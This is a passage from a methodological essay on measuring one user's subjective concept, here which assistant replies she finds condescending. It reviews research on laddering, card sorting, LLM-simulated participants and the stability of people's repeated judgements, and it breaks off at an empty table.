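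A student who says "yes" to nearly everything will produce two-way links by accident. To allow for this, van Rekom and Wierenga simulated 10,000 random grids for each student, keeping the number of times each concept served as a means and as an end. One student had 10 two-way pairs, close to the average of 8.84 expected by chance. Only 10 of the 121 students they could test this way had significantly more than chance, but the excess was significant when the students' results were combined (p = 0.001). A second study, with employees of a software house, also found more two-way links than expected by chance in all three versions of its questionnaire. The 2007 journal version, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data*, concludes that anyone who relies on the hierarchy should test it first.

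The choice of concepts limits what we can conclude from these studies. The eleven from the student interviews were the ones people most often gave as reasons, and the software study used concepts from the upper half of its value map. These are abstract concepts, and concrete attributes were mostly missing. Two-way links are most plausible between abstract concepts. Feeling fine and developing, for example, can each lead to the other. But Joan probably wouldn't say that she wants to stay independent so that her assistant will quote a dose range, so the lower rungs of her ladder may have a clear direction even if the upper ones don't.

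Hinkle's own data also cast doubt on the hierarchy. Hinkle had people complete implications grids, which record whether a change on one construct would bring a change on another. A relationship is hierarchical only if A implies B, B implies C, and A also implies C. Hinkle knew this but never tested for it. Bell, Caputi and Miller (2016) did so in *Modeling hierarchical relationships in Hinkle's implications grid data*, using the 28 grids in the appendix of Hinkle's thesis. If laddering moves upward, the starting constructs should imply the laddered ones more than the reverse. After modeling the data, Bell and colleagues found no difference between the average implications in the two directions. Butt (1995), in *Ordinal relationships between constructs*, had already argued that laddering often fails to reach more abstract constructs, and blamed the idea of constructs as a system in the head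 that controls behavior.

#### The last answer is not always the most important

If the levels are doubtful, an answer's place on the ladder is a poor guide to how much it matters. Van Rekom and Wierenga had students rate the importance of the eleven concepts from 1 to 7. These ratings had almost no correlation with a concept's level in the value map (−0.09), but a correlation of 0.74 with its centrality, the number of links going in and out. "Get far in your career" was high on the map but not very important to the students, while "be motivated" had the most links.

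Eleven concepts is a small sample for comparing correlations. The comparison also favored centrality, because its scores came from the same survey as the importance ratings, while the map came from the twenty earlier interviews. Still, a simple count of how often each concept appeared in those interviews as a reason for something else had a correlation of 0.60 with importance.

Van Rekom and Wierenga suspect that once an interview has passed a person's best-connected concept, further "why" questions lead away from it, and that the interview itself may produce the highest rungs. Joan might have said "I stay independent" only because the interviewer was still waiting for an answer. She could ladder several constructs to see which reasons keep coming up, then rate the importance of those reasons directly.

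### Thirty-one farmers and two maps

Value maps introduce further choices, and *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited* (Kilwinger and van Dam, 2021) shows how much these matter. Kilwinger and van Dam interviewed 31 Ugandan farmers about where to get banana plants. Each farmer compared nine sources, such as a nursery, a neighbor and a government research organisation, three at a time. For each construct, the interviewers then laddered up from the end the farmer preferred. Each farmer produced seven attributes and sixteen ladders on average.

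Coding produced 88 constructs and 420 different direct links between them. Of these links, 47% appeared only once, and 60% were each mentioned by only one farmer. A diagram of all 420 would be unreadable, so Kilwinger and van Dam had to decide which to keep.

There are two common ways to count. One counts every mention of a link, and the other counts each farmer at most once per link. Kilwinger and van Dam tried both, with cut-offs that kept about an eighth of the links either way:

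| | Every mention, cut-off 6 | Each farmer once, cut-off 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Links shown | 53 | 51 |
| Attributes shown (of 40) | 10 | 15 |
| Consequences shown (of 23) | 21 | 20 |
| Values shown (of 25) | 15 | 6 |

Counting every mention kept more than half the values on the map, while the other counting rule kept fewer than a quarter. The results differ because ladders from different attributes often meet at the same consequence, and the farmer then repeats the steps above it, which are counted again under the first rule. A reader of the map made with the second rule could easily conclude that these farmers had few values in mind when choosing plants. Popular laddering programs use different rules, and most published papers don't say which one they applied.

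Coding can also hide disagreement. Some farmers in the study preferred traditional varieties for their taste and long life, and others preferred improved ones for their big bunches. When Kilwinger and van Dam merged the two into "cultivar type", the map gained links from cultivar type to disease resistance and adaptability. It no longer showed which type the farmers wanted, or that they disagreed about which one gave them those benefits. Merging Joan's and her brother's answers in the same way would produce a link from "tone" to "respect" that is true of both but wouldn't help in writing a reply to either.

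A missing link is also hard to interpret. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine one group of farmers who connect low pesticide use with health and another who don't. The second group may care less about health, may not know about the risk, or may be organic growers for whom pesticides never come up. If Joan never mentions safety in her ladders, she may take it for granted, so a developer shouldn't conclude that she would give it up for a more direct answer.

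Even the assumption that attributes lead to values did not always hold. Some farmers wanted money to expand the farm, and others wanted to expand the farm to make money. Kilwinger and van Dam think this is natural for producers, who reinvest their profits.

#### Why the maps describe groups

A value map is meant to show what people share. In the Ugandan study, a cut-off of just two farmers would remove 60% of the links, because only one farmer made each of them. That may not matter for marketing, since airline seats are designed for many passengers. But the links most likely to disappear are the ones that distinguish Joan's concept from other people's.

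Later work often focuses even less on the individual. *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum* (2025) laddered thirteen unemployed people about agreeing to the terms of online services, then surveyed 204 others to weight the resulting values separately for employed and unemployed people. The weights might help in designing consent forms for either group, but they wouldn't show how a particular unemployed person ranks the same values. Laddering that person would take an extra interview.

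### Checking one person's ladder

Few studies, if any, ladder the same people twice and compare the results. In this tradition, the studies that retest individuals use repertory grids. Neimeyer and colleagues (2001) noted in *Snakes versus ladders* that few people had tried to validate laddering, despite its popularity.

We can't apply the grid figures directly to whole ladders, because each answer on a ladder depends on the one before. Nobody knows the right figure for ladders, but suppose each of the three answers above Joan's starting construct had a 70% chance of recurring whenever the answer before it recurred, in line with Hunt's figure for grids. The full ladder would then recur only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). She might still reach "I stay independent" through different answers, so the top answer could recur more often than the full ladder.

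Joan could arrange a small retest. After a few weeks, someone would ladder her again from "treats me as capable" without showing her the old ladder. They could then show her each link from both interviews, in both directions and in random order, and ask whether she agrees. If she had only forgotten to mention a reason the second time, she should still accept it when she sees it, although people also accept reasons that just sound good.

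#### Korenini's consistency check

Korenini's Consistent Laddering lets the interviewer check a ladder within a single interview. The participant gives reasons and also rates the elements on every construct in the ladder. If one construct leads to the next, the ratings on the two should match. For example, a participant who says that wealthy people wear expensive clothes should rate a particular wealthy person as wearing them. If the ratings differ, the interviewer asks why, and may learn that the wealthy person is stingy, a construct the ladder had missed.

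Joan's six replies from the grid can show how this works. Both constructs run from 1 to 5, with 5 the end she prefers:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats me as capable | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gives me the numbers and the reasons | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The rows match except for reply B, "No, that dose is too high", where they differ by 3. Korenini's measure, the error of anticipation, cubes the differences, adds them and takes the cube root, which gives 3 here, then divides by the largest possible distance. If that distance means all six replies being off by four points, it is the cube root of 6 × 64, or 7.27, and the error is 41 on a scale from 0 to 100. Three replies off by one point each would give only 20. Cubing makes one large mismatch count more than several small ones, which could come from ordinary imprecision in rating.

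The interviewer would now ask about reply B. Joan might explain that a blunt "no" treats her as an adult who can take it, even though it leaves out the right dose. So giving the numbers is only one way of treating her as capable. If a developer had written the filter to hide every reply without numbers and reasons, it would have hidden reply B, which she doesn't find condescending.

A high error can have other causes. The interviewer may have misunderstood, the label may be vague, or the participant may have changed the subject, as in Korenini's imagined conversation about winter sports that starts with the weight of the equipment and drifts to the weather up north. Some people are also inconsistent. A high error is therefore a reason to ask another question, and Korenini built a program called CLAD so that interviewers could calculate the error while the participant was still there to answer.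 A low error is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who has just said that one thing leads to another may rate the replies to match.

### Interviews run by language models

A good laddering interview takes a trained interviewer and considerable time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Tim Rietz and Alexander Maedche built Ladderbot, a text chatbot. According to their university's announcement, KIT's *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022), people who used it gave twice as many answers, and their answers were about 30% longer. LadderChat, by Hanschmann and colleagues, used a large language model to ladder participants about smartwatches. Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026), in *LadderTeam*, describe that work as preliminary but encouraging. Outside laddering, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, compared four kinds of question in interviews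 that language models conducted with 64 people.

Aithal and colleagues' own system, LadderTeam, uses language models to interview people about software. A person looks at a mock-up of a screen and makes a vague comment, such as "something feels off". One model generates four possible meanings for the person to choose from, and then generates questions about their reasons. A second model checks for repetitive questions and changes of subject. A "value" in this system is a concrete design requirement that programmers could act on, so it has little in common with what Hinkle was looking for.

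To compare interviewers fairly, Aithal and colleagues replaced human interviewees with two scripts, one simulating a reluctant user and the other a terse one. Each script repeated itself if the interviewer asked a generic question, and moved towards a fixed final answer if the question built on the user's own words. Four models each used three interviewing methods on three problems, with three repeats per script, for a total of 216 interviews.

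The interviewers brought 214 of the interviews (99.1%) to a natural finish but reached the scripted final answer in only 175 (81.0%). At least 39 interviews therefore appeared to succeed without reaching that answer, usually because the interviewer had accepted an earlier answer as the last one. Interviewers succeeded less often with the terse script (75.9%) than with the reluctant one (86.1%). The method based on attributes, consequences and values did best, reaching the final answer in 94.4% of the reluctant interviews and 83.3% of the terse ones. In some runs GPT-5.5 got every answer right by asking aggressive, repetitive questions, a problem that the success rate doesn't measure.

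A script has a true final answer, written in advance, but Joan may not have one. Persistent questioning always helps with a script, but it could lead her to invent the kind of top rung that van Rekom and Wierenga worry about. She could also pick a multiple-choice option because it sounds sensible, or change her mind halfway through, which a script can't do. Aithal and colleagues' pilot included only one human, alongside seven simulated users. The 81.0% therefore measures how well the models reach a final answer that already exists, not the chance that such an interview would capture what Joan means.

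Unlike scripts, people can get annoyed by laddering. The Association for Qualitative Research warns in its glossary entry, *Laddering*, that the repeated "why" can be intrusive and stressful. Joan might well find it condescending if a chatbot made her justify herself five times.

Even a good interview may not be enough to predict what a person will decide. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) gave participants pairs of decision questions and checked whether both answers took the same stance. The stances matched only 33% of the time. A language model working from the full interviews predicted matches 48% of the time, and it was right about which participants were consistent only about half the time, roughly the same as chance. An assistant that wrote Joan's ladder up as instructions and followed them might likewise be more consistent than Joan. Whether she would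 welcome that depends on the cases where she disagrees with what the ladder implies, so she would need to judge some new replies before seeing its implications for them.

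## Card sorts: grouping examples and naming the groups

In a card sort, Joan gets many replies at once, each printed on a card. She puts the cards that seem to belong together into piles and names each pile. She doesn't have to rate anything or explain why it matters. Website designers use card sorts to decide which pages should go under which menu heading. Their research doesn't always apply to Joan's sort, because they want an arrangement that suits most visitors and she wants one that suits her.

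### Open, closed and hybrid sorts

In an open sort, Joan makes up the piles herself. In a closed sort, somebody gives her the piles, such as "condescending" and "fine", and she only decides where each card goes. A hybrid sort gives her some piles and lets her add more.

Joan should start with an open sort, because ready-made piles can influence what she reports. Once she has her own piles, she can sort new replies quickly with a closed sort, and each card she places is also a label that a filter could learn from. A hybrid sort can show that her list of piles is incomplete. If she starts a new pile for replies that bury the answer in caveats, her first batch probably had none.

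In a single sort, each card can go in only one pile. Reply A ("What a great question!") talks down to Joan and could also have been written for anybody, but she has to choose one pile for it. *Using repeated single criterion card sorting* (2025), a protocol for user researchers, has people sort the same cards several times, each time by a new criterion of their own. Joan might sort first by whether a reply talks down to her, then by its style, then by whether it uses her history. Each sort resembles a row of her grid, with named piles in place of ratings. One pile can be for "don't know" or "not applicable". If the researcher demonstrates the method first, the example should be about an unrelated topic so that it doesn't suggest categories to her. Joan should also say which piles she would like more of, because the researcher can't tell from a name like "cheerleading" whether she enjoys it.

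### Comparing two sorts pair by pair

Suppose Joan does one open sort of her six replies in March and another in May:

- In March she makes two piles, "talks down to me" (A, D, E) and "treats me as capable" (B, C, F).
- In May she makes three, "cheerleading" (A, D), "straight to business" (B, E) and "knows my history" (C, F).

The names and the number of piles have changed, so we can't match the piles one to one. But every sort puts any two cards either together or apart, and we can compare those decisions. Six cards make 15 pairs (6 × 5 / 2):

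| | Together in May | Apart in May |
|---|---|---|
| Together in March | 2 (AD, CF) | 4 (AE, DE, BC, BF) |
| Apart in March | 1 (BE) | 8 (all the rest) |

The two sorts treat 10 of the 15 pairs alike, which gives an agreement of 0.67, known as the Rand index. Most of that comes from pairs that were apart both times, and many pairs would be apart whatever Joan did. To see how many matches chance would produce, imagine that she dealt the cards at random into piles of the same sizes. March has 6 pairs together and May has 3, so on average 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2 pairs would be together both times. Similarly, 9 × 12 / 15 = 7.2 pairs would be apart both times. Chance alone would therefore produce 8.4 matches. The adjusted Rand index measures how far the sorts get from there towards a perfect 15:

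(10 − 8.4) / (15 − 8.4) = 0.24

Like kappa, the index is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match, so 0.24 is low. This may not mean that Joan changed her mind about anything, because she sorted by how the replies treat her in March and by their style in May. If asked in May to sort again by "talks down to me", she might have reproduced the March piles exactly. A low score between two open sorts can mean that the person picked a different criterion. With repeated sorts, a researcher can match the criteria before counting the pairs.

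The pair count also doesn't depend on the names of the piles. If in May Joan had put A, D and E under "treats me as capable" and B, C and F under "talks down to me", all 15 pairs would match even though every reply had switched piles. When the piles have the same names both times, as in a closed sort, counting how many cards moved makes more sense.

### Why similar groups of people produce similar sorts

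When many people sort the same cards, researchers usually give each pair of cards a similarity score, the percentage of people who put the two together. *Cross-study Reliability of the Open Card Sorting Method* (Katsanos, Avouris and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different groups of similar people arrive at similar scores, using six open sorts with 140 technology students and practitioners. Three groups sorted 38 items for a travel website, and three others sorted 55 items for an online shop.

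The scores from groups that had sorted the same items correlated at 0.61 to 0.93, with lower rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.85. When the researchers turned each group's scores into a menu, any two menus for the same site agreed on 63% to 93% of the items. Katsanos and colleagues conclude that a designer may need to run only one study. That seems reasonable when agreement is near 93%, but at 63% more than a third of the items would be in different places.

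These results don't show whether any one person would sort the same way again. Suppose 60% of a group put replies A and E together. Perhaps 60% of the members always do so and the rest never do, or perhaps every member is unsure and does so six times out of ten. In either case, a second group of the same kind would show about 60%. But if every member is unsure, only 52% of them would treat the pair the same way next time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

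Studies of card sorts often use "reliability" to mean agreement between people. For example, *Assessing Clustering Methods to Establish Reliability and Consensus in Card Sorting Tasks* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) found that different clustering methods gave similar groupings, and took the similarity between sorters as a sign of inter-rater reliability. But a person could sort the cards the same way every month without agreeing with anyone else, so agreement between people doesn't measure whether each person is consistent over time.

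#### Sorting only some of the cards

When there are many cards, researchers often give each person a random selection. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025), in *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models?*, tested this on 160 people in the UK. Half sorted electrical appliances and half sorted banking terms, and in each half some people got all 50 cards and others got a random 30. The similarity scores from the full and reduced sets correlated at 0.93 for appliances and 0.78 for banking.

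The names of the piles changed more. People who sorted the reduced set of appliances used "small" and "large" eight times each in their pile names, while people who sorted the full set never used either word. In both subjects, the most popular themes also looked less popular with the reduced set, and some rarer ones looked more common. The cards people are given evidently affect which distinctions they notice.

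The shortcut has a further problem for a single user, because it relies on other people to compare the pairs that each sorter misses. Someone who sorts thirty of fifty cards sees 435 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 36%. With forty sorters, about fourteen will have seen any given pair. If Joan sorted only thirty of her fifty replies, nobody would have compared the remaining 64% of pairs. She could instead do an open sort of thirty, then place the other twenty in the same piles, adding new ones if necessary.

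The results also depend on the subject. When Kuric and colleagues compared random subgroups of people who had sorted the same full set, the subgroups' scores correlated at 0.91 on average for appliances but only 0.68 for banking terms, which are more abstract and less familiar. Whether a reply is condescending is also an abstract question, so the appliance results are probably too optimistic a guide.

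### Retesting the same person

Katsanos and colleagues left having the same people sort again to later work, and Pampoukidou and Katsanos (2021) took this up in *Test-Retest Reliability of the Open Card Sorting Method*. Researchers have retested individuals for much longer with Q-sorts, in which a person ranks statements by placing a fixed number of them in each column.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 35 people sorted 140 statements about values into nine columns, scored from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest). Each end column held only 8 statements, while the middle column held 28, so someone who thought 50 statements were vital could still give only 8 of them the top score.

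The fixed numbers make the correlation between two sorts easy to interpret. If d is the number of columns a statement moves and s is its score, then

r = 1 − Σd² / (2 × Σs²)

For the 140 statements, Σs² is 640. At a correlation of 0.80, Σd² is therefore 256, so a statement typically moves about 1.35 columns (the square root of 256 / 140). At 0.95, the typical move is about two thirds of a column.

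Fairweather (1981) cites two early retests in *Reliability and Validity of Q-Method Results*. Kahle and Lee found correlations above 0.95 when people repeated a sort after one or two weeks, and Kerlinger reported 0.81 for one person who re-sorted 90 items after eleven months. Fairweather points out that nobody yet knew whether people whose attitudes hadn't changed would repeat their sorts once enough time had passed for them to forget the first ones.

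Most recent figures on how consistently people repeat a card sort come from studies of other topics. In *A Study on South Korean College Students' Perceptions of Gratitude*, three people sorted 40 statements twice, a week apart, and the average correlation between their two sorts was 0.68. Five women did the same with 35 statements for *Perceived cardiovascular disease risk among multi-ethnic postmenopausal women residing in Korea*, and the correlation was above 0.80. *Typology of civil engineers' mental model about artificial intelligence* retested two people. According to the gratitude study, researchers usually retest two to six people and accept an average correlation of 0.7.

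These correlations are higher than the 0.60 or so typical of repertory grids, but the comparison isn't fair. Many of the grid figures describe relationships between constructs, while a Q-sort correlation describes where the person placed the statements. A few statements that the person would always put at one end or the other can also raise the Q-sort correlation considerably. Two to six people are too few to show how much individuals differ.

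In Fairweather's retest of how Missouri landowners regarded their woodland, the types of owner were more stable than some of the individual owners. An earlier study by Lewis had found three types, and Fairweather found three similar ones among mostly different people a year or two later. Seven of Lewis's participants sorted again. They had all fitted their types closely the first time, so they should have been the least likely to change. Five still fitted the same type best. But the owner with the closest fit in the first study, 0.83 with a type that valued the beauty of the woods, now fitted the cattle-farming type best (0.56) and the original type less well (0.42). Some of this movement could be due to Fairweather's rewording of 17 of the 60 statements.

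Joan could also Q-sort her replies from most to least condescending. A retest would then show whether the order had changed, but not whether she had become stricter, because each column holds a fixed number of replies. To show that, she would need to mark where the filter should start hiding replies in both sorts.

### Letting somebody else do the sorting

Joan won't want to sort hundreds of replies herself, so a developer might hope that other people could do it for her. *Novices Perform Like Experts on a Closed Card Sort* found that novices in a subject came closer to experts' results in a closed sort than in an open one. The researchers concluded that novices can help in the later stages of developing a measure but not at the start.

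Joan is the only expert on what she finds condescending. Other people probably can't guess her piles, but they may be able to use them once she has named them. Her brother would be a good test because his taste is very different from hers. He could take forty replies she has already sorted and try to place them where she did, using only the names of her piles. If he succeeds, the names convey her meaning fairly well. If he keeps putting blunt replies under "talks down to me", she needs to add definitions or examples. Some of his correct placements will be luck, since he would get about half right by guessing between two piles of equal size.

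#### Simulated sorts

A language model is a cheaper substitute for human participants. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025), in *Card Sorting Simulator*, had models re-create 28 open sorts in which 1,399 people had taken part. They tried three approaches with GPT-4o, in which the model either played each participant separately, estimated how often people would put each pair of cards together, or wrote one overall grouping for everybody. They compared the resulting groups with those of the participants, using the adjusted Rand index among other measures.

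Simulating individual participants gave the worst results, with an average index of 0.10, compared with 0.39 for estimating the pairs and 0.42 for writing one grouping. In 5 of the 28 studies, all the simulated participants produced identical sorts. In the others, the simulated sorts were too noisy to show a clear pattern. Agreement with people was lower when the labels on the cards were complex.

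Adding information about the participants to the prompt didn't improve the overall grouping, which scored 0.42 with or without the instructions people had received and any available details such as age and gender. Only eight studies came with such details, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. But it isn't surprising that they made little difference, because people who share these details can still want different things. Joan is a 61-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, and plenty of people who fit that description, unlike her, like being told they are doing brilliantly.

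GPT-4o is now an old model. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, later tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 on a different task, predicting where people would first click on a screen, and compared the predictions with real clicks from 3,431 people. Neither detailed personas nor GPT-5.2's step-by-step reasoning made the simulated clicks much more like the real ones. This result may not carry over to sorting text, because clicking depends on seeing the screen. UXtweak, the company that funded the simulator study, also recruits human participants for researchers, so it has a commercial interest in whether models can replace them.

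A simulated sort can be repeatable without being right. When GPT-4o wrote the overall grouping four times for each study, its index typically varied by only about 0.05. Zheng and colleagues had twelve language models do the same Q-sort as their human participants, ten times at each of two randomness settings. Some models gave nearly the same ranking every time, but their rankings weren't necessarily close to the human ones. Running a simulated Joan ten times would measure only the model's consistency.

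For an unusual user, a simulated sort is more useful as a contrast. A model could sort Joan's replies before she does, without any description of her, to show roughly what the most obvious grouping is. It might put replies C and E together because both contain medical advice, whereas Joan separates them because E tells her to keep her insulin in the fridge. Somebody could then show her again all the pairs on which she and the model differ. If she still separates C and E, the written version of her concept needs to include that distinction, because the model is unlikely to make it unprompted.

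## How steady people's own judgements are

When Joan's grid changes between March and May, the cause could be a vague label, a misread scale or a shift in her own judgement. Asking people to choose between two options helps separate these causes, because the question is hard to misunderstand. If their answers still change, their judgements are probably unsteady.

### The same question in ten sessions

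In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in up to five ways: years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours of work they could do afterwards, and obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three meant to be easy and three meant to divide people, appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed answers from the 52 of 82 recruits who had answered at least 300 questions. The smaller study, which used four features and showed each repeated pair once per session, included 19 people in its analysis.

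For each repeated pair, the researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable. The lowest possible score is 50%, but a person who tossed a coin every time would average about 59% over twenty answers, because random answers usually don't split evenly.

On the easy pairs, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. The averages were 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the three divisive pairs, and 89.7% on the one pair that really divided people in the smaller study. People departed from their usual choice about 10% to 14% of the time on these pairs. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%, but no divisive pair had an average departure rate as high as 18%. Individuals made their usual choice between 50% and 100% of the time on the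 divisive pairs, and only 5 of the 52 always made the same choice on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't explain much of this instability. In the larger study, participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Slower answers were no steadier. Stability was 93.1% for all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1% for those that took at least nine seconds. On the divisive pairs, people were slower when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

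Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether people were inconsistent because they had too many features to compare. But people were 99% stable on one of the easy pairs, even though it differed in all five features, as the divisive pairs did.

The best explanation they found was that some decisions were close calls. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. The further apart the two patients' scores were, the more stable the participant tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on the divisive pairs. Some of this link is built in, because the answers to the repeated pairs also helped to determine the weights. However, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) estimated the weights from the other pairs only and still found less stability on closer decisions. In that study,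 404 participants completed three to five sessions and, by the same definition, departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

If Joan is similar, she will reject "What a great question!" every time but waver over a slightly patronizing reply. This makes her filter harder to build, because the slightly patronizing replies are the ones that show where she draws the line. She might also have no preference in some of these cases, and answer differently each time without having changed her mind.

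### Repeated judgements of text

Judgements of text can be less steady than choices about kidneys. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of them. They repeated their preference 73.9% of the time when they had first called one reply "much" better, and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, but the pattern matches the kidney studies, and users can easily say how strong each preference is.

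In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 people labelled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same label 74.4% of the time when choosing between "offensive" and "not offensive", which is close to the choice Joan's filter has to make. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so the figure for ordinary posts is probably higher. People were no more consistent on a task that didn't involve value judgements, deciding whether one sentence followed from another (72.6%).

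These participants agreed with one another about offensiveness 68.3% of the time, six points less than they agreed with themselves. In Marti and colleagues' experiment on animals and politicians, people agreed with themselves 88% of the time and with one another about 50%. So whether a disagreement between two people reflects different concepts depends on the material, and a developer can't tell without asking each of them twice. Few researchers do this; Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

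Survey answers are a little steadier. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults the same questions about politics, religion, family and other subjects twice, two weeks apart, and 79.5% of the answers were the same both times (*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*).

### Concept revision

People sometimes change their judgements because they have refined the concept. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, called this "concept evolution" and showed that it leads to inconsistent labels. In a test reported in *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and their labels matched 81.7% of the time on average. For six of the nine, the changes were too lopsided to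 be noise.

The test behind that last result is simple enough for Joan to use. Suppose she labels 200 posts twice and changes 37 of them. If she has only been inconsistent, about as many posts should go from "condescending" to "fine" as from "fine" to "condescending". Suppose instead that 27 go one way and 10 the other. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the total:

(27 − 10)² / 37 = 7.8

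Noise alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so Joan has probably become more lenient. But a balanced result wouldn't prove that her concept had stayed the same, because she might have started accepting praise from other patients and rejecting an equal number of posts for some new reason.

Kulesza and colleagues addressed this with a tool that let people sort items into named groups within "yes" and "no", and move, merge or split those groups as they worked. In Amershi's example, someone labelling pictures of cats makes separate groups for lions and cat posters. People revised their labels more often with this tool than with ordinary labelling, and their labels also became more consistent, perhaps because the revisions brought early labels into line with later decisions. If Joan had a group called "praise from other patients", she could relabel all of those posts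 at once when she changed her mind.

Concepts can also change within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners used a tool called EvalGen to write automatic checks for the output of a language model that picked out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. As they graded the model's answers, they added new criteria and changed what the existing ones meant, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Several went back to change earlier grades. Two practitioners started by grading instead of choosing criteria, and one of them said that grading had revealed rules missing from the model's instructions. Another, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at twenty examples first. Nobody repeated the task later, so we don't know whether the new criteria lasted.

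This suggests that Joan shouldn't fix her definition of "condescending" before she starts labelling. She could label a first batch, write the definition, and then recheck the batch against it. Systems that turn a concept into a classifier can be designed to allow such revisions.

### Noise, real change and learning what one thinks

A person's answer can change for at least three reasons. The change may be noise, perhaps because the case was close or the person was tired. The person may have changed their mind. Or they may have had no settled view at first and formed one by answering. Averaging repeated answers deals with noise, and a real change of mind calls for an update, but if the person is still forming a view, it is too early to build anything permanent on their answers.

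Keswani and colleagues tried to separate these by looking at decision rules as well as answers. They fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in a session, then checked how often the models from different sessions made the same predictions. Splitting people at the median on both measures gave four groups:

| | Steady decision rule | Changing decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
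| Changing answers | 55 people | 153 people |

Both groups with steady answers relied on fewer features over time, and the 147 people who were steady on both measures also gave more weight to their most important feature. The 55 people whose answers changed while their rule stayed much the same used many features throughout, so noise or close calls may explain most of their changes. The 153 people in the last group kept shifting the weight they gave to different features.

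Fitted rules can differ between sessions even when a person's real rule hasn't changed, because 60 answers aren't enough to determine it exactly. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by generating answers from a fixed rule and fitting models to them. In their larger study, models fitted to different sessions agreed on 88.6% of possible pairs when the answers came from the fixed rule, and 79.6% when they came from real participants. More than half of the apparent instability (11.4 of 20.4 points) would therefore have appeared even with a perfectly consistent person. The rest could come from noise in the answers or changes in the rule.

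Even a clear shift in someone's judgements can be hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who come to rely on fewer features may be tired and making less effort, or may have worked out what matters to them. A developer should trust the early answers in the first case and the later ones in the second. Because the choices alone can't show which explanation is right, Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons too.

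The reasons people give for their choices aren't always reliable evidence. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI replies and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the page asking for the explanation showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many justified the choice they hadn't made. One person rejected a reply that called the morning star "the brightest object in the sky" apart from the sun and moon, then praised that detail as specific and accurate.

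Wu concludes that people partly construct preferences while answering. The experiment supports this for casual judgements of unfamiliar text, but people can have a preference and still miss a swap. Some explanations matched the reply the person had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Joan, who has used insulin for twenty years, would probably object if told she had liked a reminder to keep it in the fridge. She may be less likely to notice a swap between two replies that differ only slightly in tone.

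Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a shortcut for telling subjective items from ambiguous ones, but their own test didn't support it. They suggested that an item is probably subjective if people disagree with one another but each is consistent, and probably ambiguous if people also disagree with themselves. In the test, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They rarely agreed, and the labels they settled on had no significant relationship with how consistent people had been.

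Joan could learn more by labelling the same replies three times at equal intervals, say in March, May and July. If her answers are only noisy, all three pairs of sessions should differ by about the same amount. If her concept is drifting steadily, March and July should differ most. If she was still working out what she thinks in March but had settled by May, May and July should be closer to each other than either is to March. With only thirty replies, chance could easily hide these patterns, so a hundred or more would be better. When she notices that she has changed an answer, she should also note why, though she may be making up the reason on the spot.

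### How accurate a model could be

Unsteady answers limit how well any model can match them. Suppose Joan has a settled judgement of every reply, and in each session she independently departs from it with probability e. Two sessions disagree about a reply when she departs in exactly one of them, so the chance of disagreement is

d = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

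If Joan's sessions disagree on 15% of replies, e is about 8%, so a filter that matched her settled judgement perfectly would agree with a new session about 92% of the time. Her own sessions agree with each other only 85% of the time because both are noisy, whereas the filter is not. Her agreement with herself is therefore not the highest score a filter can reach.

The formula applies only to disagreement between two sessions. Boerstler and colleagues measured departures from each person's usual choice, which is already an estimate of e. Their least stable pair had a figure of 14.2%, so a perfect model would match about 86% of answers. If we mistook the 14.2% for disagreement between two sessions, we would get 92% instead. Sorting the studies by definition gives these rough ceilings:

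| Study | Changed answers | What counts as a change | Highest possible match |
|---|---|---|---|
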